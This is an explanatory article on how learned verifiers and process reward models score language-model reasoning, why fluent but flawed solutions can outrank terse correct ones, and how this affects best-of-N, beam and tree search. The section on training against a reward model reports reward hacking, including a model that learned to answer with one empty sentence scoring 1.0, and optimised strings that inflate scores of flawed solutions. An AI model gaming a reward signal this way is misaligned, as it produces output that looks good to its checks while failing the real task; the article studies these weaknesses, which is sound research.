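# Why learned verifiers rank fluent but flawed reasoning above terse correct solutions, and what this does to search over language-model outputs

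## How a learned verifier scores reasoning and steers a search

A learned verifier is a model trained to score another model's reasoning. Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out steps. They choose each word partly at random, so ten attempts at one problem can give ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. The verifier, usually a language model with extra training, gives each attempt a numerical score, and a search procedure uses the scores to choose which attempt to return or which unfinished attempt to continue. The verifier needs no answer key during the search, so developers can apply it to questions whose answers nobody has checked.

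The verifier's mistakes carry over to the search. One such mistake is to score a fluent but wrong solution above a short, correct one. Fluency here means how natural, connected and well presented a text is, whether or not it is true.

Suppose three pens cost 4 dollars and we want the cost of twelve. The answer is 16 dollars. Below are two attempts, with invented verifier scores for each step.

| Step | Terse solution | Score | Fluent solution | Score |
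|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 = 4 × 3. | 0.80 | To find the total, we first work out the price of a single pen by dividing 4 dollars by 3. | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 = 16. | 0.78 | This comes to about 1.33 dollars, which we can conveniently round to 1.30. | 0.92 |
| 3 | | | Multiplying by the twelve pens we need, we arrive at a total of 15.60 dollars. | 0.90 |

Only the second fluent step introduces a mistake. The first is true, and the third is sound multiplication of a bad number.

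Real verifiers also give high scores to flawed solutions. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about a man who replaces a 60-dollar cable package with Netflix at 10 dollars and two other services at 10 dollars each, with 20% off the pair. He saves 34 dollars. One solution treated 10 dollars as the price of both discounted services together instead of each one, so it priced the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gave the saving as 42 dollars. A conventional verifier scored that solution 0.999.

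### Four kinds of verifier and where their labels come from

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. In mathematics, the training labels can come from an automatic check of the final answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, sampled 100 solutions per problem, marked each one right or wrong this way, and trained the model to predict the mark. Where no such check exists, developers can ask people to compare two responses and train the model to score the preferred one higher. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss as −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ maps their difference to the range from 0 to 1. Because the loss depends only on this difference, the scores have no absolute meaning.

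A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the question and the earlier steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers stopped at the first wrong step in each solution. This fits a common convention, spelled out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong. By that convention, the third step of the fluent pen solution is wrong even though its multiplication is correct.

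Human step labels are expensive, so many developers replace them with labels derived from sampled completions. A language model continues from the step a fixed number of times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, as V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. This method can label a bad step as correct. For example, a model that continued from "round to 1.30" could notice the rounding, go back and still reach 16. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still lists getting reliable step labels as the central challenge for PRMs.

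A value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) contrasts this with a process reward model, which evaluates the steps already written. The paper's training method needs no step labels. It copies the mark for the final answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) onto every step of the solution and minimises the squared error between score and mark. For a given partial solution, the score that minimises this error is the average mark of all training solutions that begin that way. If ten training solutions open with the same step and seven end correctly, the best score for that step is 0.7, which is an estimate of the chance of success.

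Correctness and value can differ. Dividing 4 by 3 is a correct first step for the pens, but it can lead to rounding, so a good value model might reasonably score it below "12 = 4 × 3". People also use the names more loosely in practice than the definitions suggest. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained what they call a PRM on sampled completions, and they note that its step scores are value estimates.

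The three types above usually produce a number directly. A generative verifier first writes a critique, then gives its verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on critiques from another language model, which was given a reference solution for comparison, and kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the known mark. The score is the probability that the verifier answers "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, averaged over 32 sampled critiques. On the cable problem, the score was 0.0015. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generative verifier that gives a verdict on every step, although its training rewards only the verdict on the final outcome.

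### From two tokens to one score

A common way to get a step score is to read it off two special tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The model assigns each token a raw number, its logit, and a softmax turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, write the score r of a step as

r = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

where l₊ is the logit of the "correct" token and l₋ that of the "incorrect" token. Only the gap between them matters. A gap of 2.94 gives 0.95, the score of the first fluent pen step, and a gap of 1.27 gives 0.78. Nothing in the formula refers to arithmetic. Both logits come from a network that has processed the whole text, so a turn of phrase can in principle move the gap just as a wrong sum can.

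To compare whole solutions, a search needs an aggregation rule that combines each solution's step scores into a single score. The wrong solution ranks first under all four common rules.

| Aggregation rule | Terse, correct | Fluent, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Last step | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The lowest fluent score (0.90) is above the highest terse score (0.80), so the minimum, the average and the last step all rank the fluent solution above the correct one. The product could put the correct solution first, but only because it shrinks with every step, which Lightman and colleagues describe as a slight bias against longer solutions. Three more steps at 0.92 would lower the fluent solution's product to 0.61, just below the terse solution's, because of the added length rather than the rounding.

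The evidence on which rule is best is mixed, and the differences are mostly small. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Snell and colleagues got their best results from the last step, while Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between all four rules. The gap was wider in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which studied translating problems into code for a formal solver. One PRM scored 0.756 with the minimum and 0.803 with the last step at ranking correct outputs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

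It seems sensible to match the rule for combining step scores to what the PRM learned to predict, as *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper uses the last score for a PRM that estimates the chance of success, because that score already covers the whole path, and the lowest score for a PRM that locates the first error.

A false positive is a wrong step or solution that the verifier accepts or scores highly. A false negative is a right step or solution that it rejects or scores low. Lightman and colleagues print several false positives from their own PRM. In one, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up the same. The solution counts five favourable cases, one for each colour, and forgets that Bob then has two balls of the colour that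 Alice gave him. It answers 1/6 when the truth is 1/3, and the PRM let the step through. (They also use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning and so gets a wrong label from the automatic check. That is a fault in the training labels, and a separate matter.)

A ranking can fail even when the verifier produces no false negatives. If the verifier accepts every solution that scores above 0.5, it correctly accepts the terse pen solution but also accepts the fluent one, which is a false positive. A search that returns the highest-scoring solution still gives the fluent one's wrong answer, 15.60. The harm from an error therefore depends on the procedure that uses the score.

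### Four ways to search

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The generator, the model that writes the solutions, produces N complete solutions, the verifier scores them, and the search returns the one with the highest score. Because the verifier acts only after every solution is complete, it does not affect coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right. A bad score can only make the search choose a wrong solution, as it does in the pens example. Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. If a second terse attempt also reached 16 with a score of 0.78, the total for 16 would be 1.56, against 0.90 for the wrong answer, and the search would return 16.

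Beam search brings the verifier in much earlier. The version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025) set out in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* goes as follows:

1. Sample K candidate first steps.
2. Score each partial solution with the verifier, keep the top b and delete the rest.
3. Sample K/b continuations of each survivor, and go back to step 2 until the survivors are complete.

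Beam search uses the verifier's scores at every round to choose which paths to keep, and it never restores a deleted path. If it keeps only one path, it deletes the terse pen solution after the first step, because that solution scores 0.80 and the other scores 0.95. The remaining path, which divides 4 by 3, is still valid, meaning it is a partial solution from which the right answer can still be reached. But if the generator then produces both "keep the price as 4/3" and "round to 1.30", and the verifier scores the rounding higher, the search deletes its last valid path. Beam search can therefore lose coverage through the verifier's mistakes, unlike best-of-N.

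Best-first search keeps its rejected options. It always extends the partial solution with the highest score so far, wherever that lies in the tree of possible solutions:

1. Start a queue that holds only the question.
2. Take out the entry with the highest score. If it is a complete solution, return it.
3. Otherwise sample several next steps, score each new partial solution with the verifier, put them all in the queue and go back to step 2.

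*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies this kind of procedure to agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, with a prompted language model supplying the scores. The verifier's scores determine the order of exploration, and entries that are not chosen stay in the queue. *What's the Plan?* (2024) prefers this method to beam search because keeping those entries lets the search abandon a path that turns out badly and try another.

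In the pens example, being able to return to an earlier path doesn't change the answer. Suppose the queue holds both first steps and ranks entries by their latest score. The search extends the fluent path at 0.95 and again at 0.92. The completed fluent solution, at 0.90, is then at the head of the queue, so the search returns its answer, 15.60. It never extends the terse path, which stays at 0.80. If the queue ranks entries by the running product of their scores, the search does go back. The completed fluent solution has dropped to 0.79, so the search extends the terse path, at 0.80. The second step lowers the terse path to 0.62, which puts the fluent solution back at the head of the queue, and the search again returns 15.60.

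Monte Carlo tree search makes second looks a matter of policy. Each round has four stages:

1. Walk down the tree from the question, choosing at each fork the branch with the best sum of two terms, its average score so far and a bonus for having had few visits.
2. Add a new step at the end of that branch.
3. Score the new partial solution with a value model, or write it out to the end and score the result.
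4. Use this score to update the averages of all the steps above it.

The verifier scores paths in the third stage, and the averages of its scores guide every later walk through the tree. The bonus for a rarely visited branch grows as the search visits other branches, so the search returns even to a low-scored path if the budget lasts. Yu and colleagues note that this backtracking makes the search less efficient. Snell and colleagues tested a related method called lookahead search. It works like beam search, except that the generator writes up to k steps beyond the step being evaluated, and the verifier scores the end of that extension. They describe it as Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration.

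In the pens example, the exploration bonus would eventually send the search down the terse path. But the verifier would still score the finished solution at 0.78, and a search that picks the higher score would still choose the flawed solution. Revisiting a path helps little when the verifier makes the same mistake at every step, because no later score corrects the earlier ones.

### A bonus for style, or blindness to the error

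Two faults could explain the pen scores. The verifier may reward style, lowering the score for the bad rounding but raising it by more for the smooth sentences. Or it may fail to detect the logical error, in which case the rounding doesn't lower the score and something else determines the ranking.

Tiwari and colleagues turn the distinction into two requirements on ΔR, the change in a solution's score after an edit. Style invariance means that ΔR should be about zero when the edit changes only the wording. Logic sensitivity means that ΔR should be strongly negative when the edit breaks the reasoning. A verifier can meet either requirement and fail the other. Length bias is one way to fail style invariance. Zheng and colleagues define it as the change in score when a step's length varies while its meaning and correctness stay fixed.

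The scores for the two original pen solutions can't show which fault a verifier has, but scores for edited versions can. Here are invented solution scores for a verifier with each fault, calculated using the minimum rule.

| Version of the solution | Style bonus | Blind to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Terse and correct (original) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fluent with the rounding error (original) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
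| Terse solution rewritten in flowing sentences | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Fluent solution cut to bare arithmetic, error kept | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Fluent solution with the rounding put right | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The first verifier does respond to the error. Correcting the rounding raises the solution's score from 0.90 to 0.98, and writing the wrong solution as bare arithmetic drops its score far below the correct one's. The second verifier's scores barely change with any of the edits, whether to the polish or to the mistake. They follow the method instead, perhaps because working out a unit price is more familiar.

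If a verifier can't detect an error, it has no basis for ranking either solution higher on correctness. Any other small influence on the score can then decide the ranking, including a bias toward fluent prose that would be too weak to matter if the verifier had caught the error. A real verifier may well both miss some errors and favor fluent prose.

The two faults need different repairs. Subtracting the effect of style would correct the first verifier's ranking, because its penalty for the error would then decide the order. It would do almost nothing for the second verifier, which has to learn to detect the bad step. The experiments on real verifiers therefore have to distinguish the two faults by varying style and logic one at a time. Counting how often wrong solutions outscore right ones is not enough on its own, since both faults raise that count.

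## Controlled edits: changing the style or the logic of a solution

In an edit experiment, researchers take a solution that a verifier has already scored, change one property of it, such as its wording or one of its numbers, and score it again. Because everything else stays the same, including the problem and the method, the edit must explain any difference between the two scores.

It is hard to change a solution's style without changing its logic, or the reverse. Researchers need thousands of edited solutions, so they often have a language model write them, and a model asked to reword a step may also fix or introduce an error. The reliability of the results therefore depends on how well the edits are checked.

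### Eight edits on two PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues took solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked where the reasoning goes wrong, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to edit them in eight ways. They scored the resulting test set, PRM-BiasBench, with the PRMs Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The last two columns show the average change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

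| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | A one-line division becomes two full sentences | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | "can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | The result comes first and the reason after it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question | A solution about Jeff's walk to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
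| Different numbers in the question | Jeff's 3 miles become 8, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption | A step gains the clause "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | The PRM sees only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits preserve a solution's meaning, so they should not change its score. The average score changes are close to zero, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.08, so few scores changed much. The edits also preserve mistakes. In the paper's example of a wordier step, both versions get x = 3 from 8x = 12, when the correct answer is 1.5.

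The way the researchers checked the edits may make these results look better than they are. GPT-4o checked that each style edit had kept the mathematics, and the researchers then inspected by hand only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. They were therefore more likely to remove a faulty edit that GPT-4o had missed if it had changed the score a lot.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The term "fluency detectors" fits the first four rows badly, because a score that ignores changes in wording detects little about wording. Their point is that text that reads like reasoning can keep a high score after its logic has been broken. This is the second fault in the pens example, failure to detect the error, rather than a bonus for style.

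The four style edits don't rule out a bonus either, because every version is fluent. Even the shortened step in the paper's example, about the height of a beanstalk, is a complete English sentence, and none of the edits reduces a solution to bare arithmetic such as "12 = 4 × 3". The near-zero averages cover only the range from fairly plain to slightly wordy prose, which is much narrower than the gap between the terse and fluent pen solutions.

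Both PRMs reacted unevenly to the other edits, and most strongly when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Tiwari and colleagues describe Qwen's score changes for unfounded assumptions as falling into two groups, one near −1 and one near zero. If nearly all the changes are close to those two values, the average of −0.78 means that about a fifth of the corrupted solutions kept their scores.

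Skywork's much smaller reaction to the same edit may not be a mistake. In the printed example, the new clause assumes that a and b are greater than 20, and nothing suggests that the later calculation uses this assumption. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which an unused assumption need not lower. Qwen's PRM is trained to identify the first wrong step, so the added clause should lower its score more. This difference in what the two models learned to predict could explain part of the difference between the columns.

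The results for mismatched questions are harder to interpret, because the paper's text and its table disagree. In the text, Skywork "reliably penalizes" the mismatch, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its high scores. In the table, Qwen has the larger average fall, 0.32 against 0.20. These can't both describe the same data. With an average of −0.20 and the reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of solutions could have lost 0.8 or more. It is therefore unclear which PRM is better at noticing that a solution belongs to another problem. On either account, though, Qwen's PRM took off no more than about a third of the scale on average. (The caption to one of the paper's figures also describes Qwen as missing the unfounded assumptions, which fits poorly with −0.78.)

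### Training a model to chase the score

GPT-4o's edits were not designed to raise the score, so a verifier could ignore them and still overrate phrasings that nobody tried. In one of two tests for such weaknesses, Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to find strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked very well on a smaller Skywork PRM, only slightly on the 7B version and not at all on Qwen's PRM.

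The other test is closer to normal practice. It used a PRM's score as the only reward for training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote solutions, the PRM scored them, and the training made high-scoring kinds of solution more likely. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition.

With the 1.5B Skywork PRM, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy never got past 3 to 4%.

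To find out what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 AIME rephrased, using the same kind of meaning-preserving edit as before. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. They attribute that share to style.

They call the remaining 57% the content component, but so few answers were right that it can't mostly reflect correct mathematics. A rephrased solution keeps its method, its number of steps and its apparent thoroughness, and any of these could have raised its score.

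The 43% figure is rough. GPT-4o may have changed more than the style when it rewrote the solutions, which would make the share too high, or left some of the rewarded style in place, which would make it too low. Rephrasing the untrained model's solutions too would have shown how much of the drop comes from rewording alone. The earlier edits suggest this effect would be small (−0.02), but those edits were made to ordinary solutions and scored with the larger Skywork PRM.

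Even so, −0.02 is far from −0.169. The most natural explanation is selection. GPT-4o's rewordings were ordinary, whereas the training tried many ways of writing and kept those that scored well. Best-of-N also selects for high scores, but it chooses from a fixed set of candidates and the generator doesn't learn from the result, so we should expect a weaker effect.

Training with Qwen's PRM failed in a different way. Within 100 steps, the average score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

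This terse solution won by leaving out the mathematics, so neither length nor elaborate prose can explain its score. Leaving out the mathematics worked because a solution's score is its lowest step score, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. A search could run into the same problem if its generator sometimes produces empty or evasive steps.

The rise in scores to 0.8 and 1.0 is stronger evidence against these PRMs than the flat accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces. With a perfect verifier, accuracy might also have stayed near zero because there were so few correct solutions to reward, but the scores would have stayed near zero too.

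### Do wordier steps score higher?

Zheng and colleagues got the opposite result on length. They asked DeepSeek, a language model, to expand each step of a solution slightly, without adding steps or correcting mistakes. They checked 300 of the expanded sentences by hand and found that 95.3% kept the original meaning. When they scored the original and expanded steps with the same PRM, the expanded steps consistently scored higher.

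They also lengthened steps by writing them out twice. Repetition adds length without improving the prose, so it could help separate length bias from a preference for good writing. However, their plot of the scores covers only the DeepSeek rewrites, which are longer and possibly also smoother.

The results may disagree with PRM-BiasBench for several reasons, the simplest being that the studies tested different verifiers. Zheng and colleagues don't name the PRM in this comparison or give the average change in score. Elsewhere in the paper they use several PRMs, some trained on human step labels and others on labels from sampled completions.

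Verifiers differ in which edits affect them most. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models (PRMs) on 4,687 solutions with three edits that leave the answer unchanged. The edits inserted extra steps that restate or re-check earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, and added confident phrases such as "clearly". Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and a DeepSeek PRM were most affected by the extra steps. Skywork's PRM and Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on automatically generated labels, were more sensitive to order. The confident phrases also made scores a less reliable guide to correctness.

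The extra steps inflated the scores of 47.6% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, while wordier text in PRM-BiasBench changed the same model's scores by only −0.01. Both results can hold because Shihab and colleagues count a score as inflated if it rises by more than 10% of its original value. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, but a rise from 0.92 to 1.00 does not. They also planted errors in half of their solutions, so many scores probably started low. Nearly half the solutions could therefore pass the 10% mark while the average barely moved.

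Their edit is also a different one, because it adds whole steps rather than words within a step. For a verifier that averages its step scores, they prove a simple rule. If a solution has k steps with average score r, and we insert m steps with average score r′, the solution's score changes by

m / (k + m) × (r′ − r)

Under averaging, added steps raise a solution's score whenever they score above its old average. The terse pen solution's two steps average 0.79. Adding two restatements that score 0.93 each raises the average by 2/4 × 0.14 = 0.07, to 0.86, without adding any reasoning. Restating a true line is an easy way to write a high-scoring step. Under the minimum rule, added steps can't raise the lowest score unless they change how the verifier scores the steps around them.

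Score ceilings could also hide a length bias. Changing numbers lowered Qwen's scores by an average of 0.85, so the scores in that test must have averaged at least 0.85 before the change, and many must have been close to 1. A softmax compresses changes near 0 and 1. Suppose extra words widen the gap between the "correct" and "incorrect" logits by 0.5. A score of 0.50 then rises to 0.62, but a score of 0.99 rises only to 0.994. Cutting words is no better as a test, because narrowing the gap by 0.5 lowers 0.99 only to 0.984. If Zheng and colleagues' steps started nearer the middle of the scale, the same bias would have been much easier to see. Comparing the logits directly would show whether the ceiling is hiding a length bias.

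Another difference is that Zheng and colleagues compared scores for single steps, whereas Tiwari and colleagues compared scores for whole solutions. This matters only if wordiness mainly raises the scores of steps that don't determine the solution's score. If it raised every step's score by 0.03, a solution score based on the minimum or last step score would also rise by 0.03.

An edit that has little effect on a verifier's average score can still change how it ranks close candidates. In PRM-BiasBench, extra words changed Skywork's scores by −0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose a wrong solution trails a correct one by 0.02. If the changes are normally distributed, making the wrong solution wordier puts it ahead about one time in five, even though wordiness lowers scores on average.

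Zheng and colleagues' selection tests suggest that such near-ties are common. For each question, they mixed eight original solutions with eight lengthened ones and had a PRM pick the solution whose lowest step score was highest. On one set of competition problems, with solutions from the model MetaMath-Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM picked solutions that averaged 649 tokens (words or pieces of words). After they subtracted an estimate of the length effect and a per-token penalty from each score, the average dropped to 338. Lengthened solutions had shorter counterparts with the same reasoning and probably similar scores, so a modest correction could switch the choice to the shorter version. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the PRM had a strong length bias, since a length penalty would also break exact ties in favour of the shorter version.

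The studies support the claim that some PRMs have a length bias, though its size is unknown. They do not support a general rule that wordier reasoning scores higher. Zheng and colleagues' result would be much more informative if they had named the model and reported the average change in score.

### Local coherence without global validity

In the logic edits, verifiers catch a mismatched number but accept a solution to the wrong problem, which raises the different question of what they are checking.

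Learned verifiers may mainly check local coherence, meaning whether each step fits the text around it. A step is locally coherent if it reuses the right numbers and applies a sensible operation to them. Locally coherent steps don't guarantee a globally valid solution, which requires that the steps together answer the question. In the cable-package problem, for example, the wrong saving followed naturally from one misread price.

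In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the verifier's input. They removed the question, replaced it with another, randomly changed the numbers in the original question, or cut part of the solution. They used two Skywork PRMs and two verifiers built on Meta's Llama 3.1, one an outcome reward model and the other a PRM.

Removing the question changed the scores least. Replacing it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest effect of the three question edits, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This matches PRM-BiasBench, where changed numbers also caused the biggest falls. A verifier can spot that kind of mismatch by comparing figures in two places, without following the argument. (Xu and colleagues measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a large change isn't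 necessarily a fall.)

They then gave the verifiers the altered inputs for best-of-N selection, while the generator always received the real question. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over four sets of mathematics problems. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a strong mathematics model, and the Llama verifiers chose among 8 from a much weaker general-purpose model.

| What the verifier sees | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Llama outcome model | Llama PRM |
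|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full solution, no question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, second half of the solution | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| A different question, full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the verifiers kept about 70% to 80% of the improvement from selection. Most of their contribution therefore comes from reading the solution alone. A verifier that sees only the solution can still catch bad arithmetic or a step that contradicts an earlier one, but not a coherent solution to a misread problem, unless the solution restates the problem correctly somewhere.

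The last row of Xu and colleagues' results suggests that the question matters more than they conclude. When given the wrong question, the Llama verifiers did slightly worse than no verifier, so they must use the question when they have one. A better reading is that they check whether the question and the solution fit together, and find no mismatch when the question is missing. Solutions also tend to repeat the important numbers from the question, so leaving it out matters less.

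The tests that remove steps are less useful, because even a perfect verifier would change its score if half the argument were missing, especially if that half contained the answer. These tests show that the verifiers' scores depend on the steps being present, but not whether they depend on the logic connecting those steps.

Shihab and colleagues tested how Math-Shepherd's scores changed when two independent steps in a solution swapped places. A verifier that followed only logical dependence would give the same score, but Math-Shepherd did not. Reordering reduced the correlation between its scores and actual correctness by 0.152, from an already modest 0.381. Scores rose by more than 10% for about a third of the solutions.

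If reordering only added random noise to the scores, the new correlation would be

ρ′ = ρ × σ / √(σ² + ν²)

where ρ is the old correlation, σ the standard deviation of the original scores and ν that of the noise. To get from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need a standard deviation about a third larger than that of the scores themselves. That is a lot for an edit that keeps every step. It suggests that Math-Shepherd depends heavily on steps arriving in the usual order, which is a matter of how the text flows. There is some doubt about the edits, though. Annotators judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions to be invalid, compared with 1.1% for added confident phrases, and although the researchers filtered out the bad ones, some may have remained.

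Local coherence also explains why Qwen's PRM gave the empty sentence a perfect score. Nothing in the sentence conflicts with the question or with earlier steps. Taking the minimum over step scores checks that no step is wrong, so a solution can pass without making any progress. To reject it, a verifier would have to check the whole solution for what is still missing.

This account points more to verifiers missing flawed logic than to their rewarding style, but it also shows why fluent solutions could benefit. Connecting phrases, restated results and consistently repeated numbers make a text more coherent, whether or not the underlying idea is right. A terse solution has fewer of these links for the verifier to check. None of these experiments tested this directly by removing the links from a fixed set of correct solutions and rescoring the solutions with the same verifier.

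### Removing the words from the steps

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, removed the words but also retrained the verifier. They split each step into a plan in ordinary language and the calculation that carries it out. They then trained separate step-level reward models on different parts of this text, using pairs of partial solutions in which one led to the right answer much more often than the other.

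Each reward model guided a search in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct proposed five next steps and the search kept the highest-scoring one. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| What the reward model reads | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All plans and calculations so far | 86.2 | 38.6 |
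| All calculations so far, no plans | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Only the latest calculation | 82.1 | 37.5 |
| All plans and calculations so far, plus the next plan without its calculation | 79.4 | 31.0 |

Removing the words made almost no difference. Over repeated runs, Ma and colleagues found no statistically significant gap on either problem set between the model given everything and the one given only calculations. A second set of reward models, built on Qwen2-7B, gave the same result.

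This is consistent with the idea that verifiers reward fluency. The success of a model trained without prose shows only that a verifier can work without it, but a model given prose might still put too much weight on it. The two models could even be equally accurate if the prose improved the full model's judgments on some problems and worsened them on others.

The results count against the stronger claim that verifiers can judge solutions only by their fluency. The model that read only calculations raised accuracy on MATH by more than 8 points. It also did better than the model that saw only the latest calculation, so it was using how the equations fit together, not just checking each one separately.

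The last row of the table supports the blindness explanation. When the reward model had to judge a plan in words before seeing the calculation, it gave almost no help on either problem set. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that reward models struggle to judge logic in ordinary language. They may be right, but the task is also harder, because a good plan can still lead to a wrong calculation. With Qwen2-7B, however, the same kind of reward model brought a gain of 3.3 points on GSM8K, about as much as reading the latest calculation alone. If reward models do struggle with logic in ordinary language, this matters most for arguments that are mainly prose, which give a verifier few equations to check.

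Ma and colleagues also noticed that searches with their reward models tended to favour solutions with fewer steps, although they had not trained the models to prefer them. They suspect that the tree search used to create their training pairs did not explore long solutions thoroughly enough, but they leave the question open. Evidently, not every step-level verifier prefers longer reasoning.

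## Benchmark measurements: how often wrong reasoning outscores right reasoning

Benchmarks can measure how often a verifier scores a wrong solution above a right one, while edit experiments show only what changes a verifier's score. Each benchmark is a fixed set of solutions or steps with known labels, so researchers can test many verifiers on the same material. A verifier succeeds on a pairwise benchmark when it scores the right response above the wrong one, and on a step-level benchmark when it accepts right steps and rejects wrong ones.

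### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether good presentation can outscore correctness. Its opening example uses the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" then raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, to 4.66, which is higher than the correct answer's score.

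The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code, each with a right and a wrong response. For maths, GPT-4o solved each problem several times, and the researchers kept one solution that reached the right answer and one that didn't. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in two plainer styles: a detailed version without Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, and a summary. With three versions of each response, every prompt gives nine pairings of a right response with a wrong one.

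| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In a Hard pairing, the wrong response is presented more elaborately. The score for each level is the percentage of pairings in which the right response gets the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

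Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, with 89.0 on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. Its Hard scores were only 28.4 in maths and 30.7 in code, meaning it scored the better-presented wrong answer higher about seven times in ten. The overall Hard score is higher because it weights four subjects equally, and the other two, chat and safety, averaged about 64.

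These scores also help distinguish a preference for style from a failure to detect errors. A verifier that couldn't tell right from wrong would average 50 over the three levels, because it would lose on Hard whatever it gained from style on Easy. Skywork's model averaged 60.6 in maths and 54.5 in code, so it could detect some errors in maths and very few in code. It also had a strong style preference. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B reward model also detected errors poorly. It scores correctness separately from verbosity, but in maths and code its correctness scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

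RM-Bench doesn't quite test terse reasoning, though. Its concise maths solutions average about 320 tokens, compared with 500 for the detailed ones without Markdown and 720 for those with it. Like the PRM-BiasBench edits, the concise solutions don't test bare arithmetic. Removing the Markdown also shortened the solutions, so even the comparison between the two detailed styles mixes formatting with length.

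Most of these reward models also learned from preferences between whole responses, including answers to open-ended chat questions, where good presentation often makes an answer better. Many searches over mathematical reasoning instead use PRMs, which learn from correctness labels. RM-Bench is strong evidence that leading preference-trained reward models in 2024 ranked fluent but flawed reasoning above terse correct solutions, but it doesn't measure PRMs.

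### Higher scores since 2025

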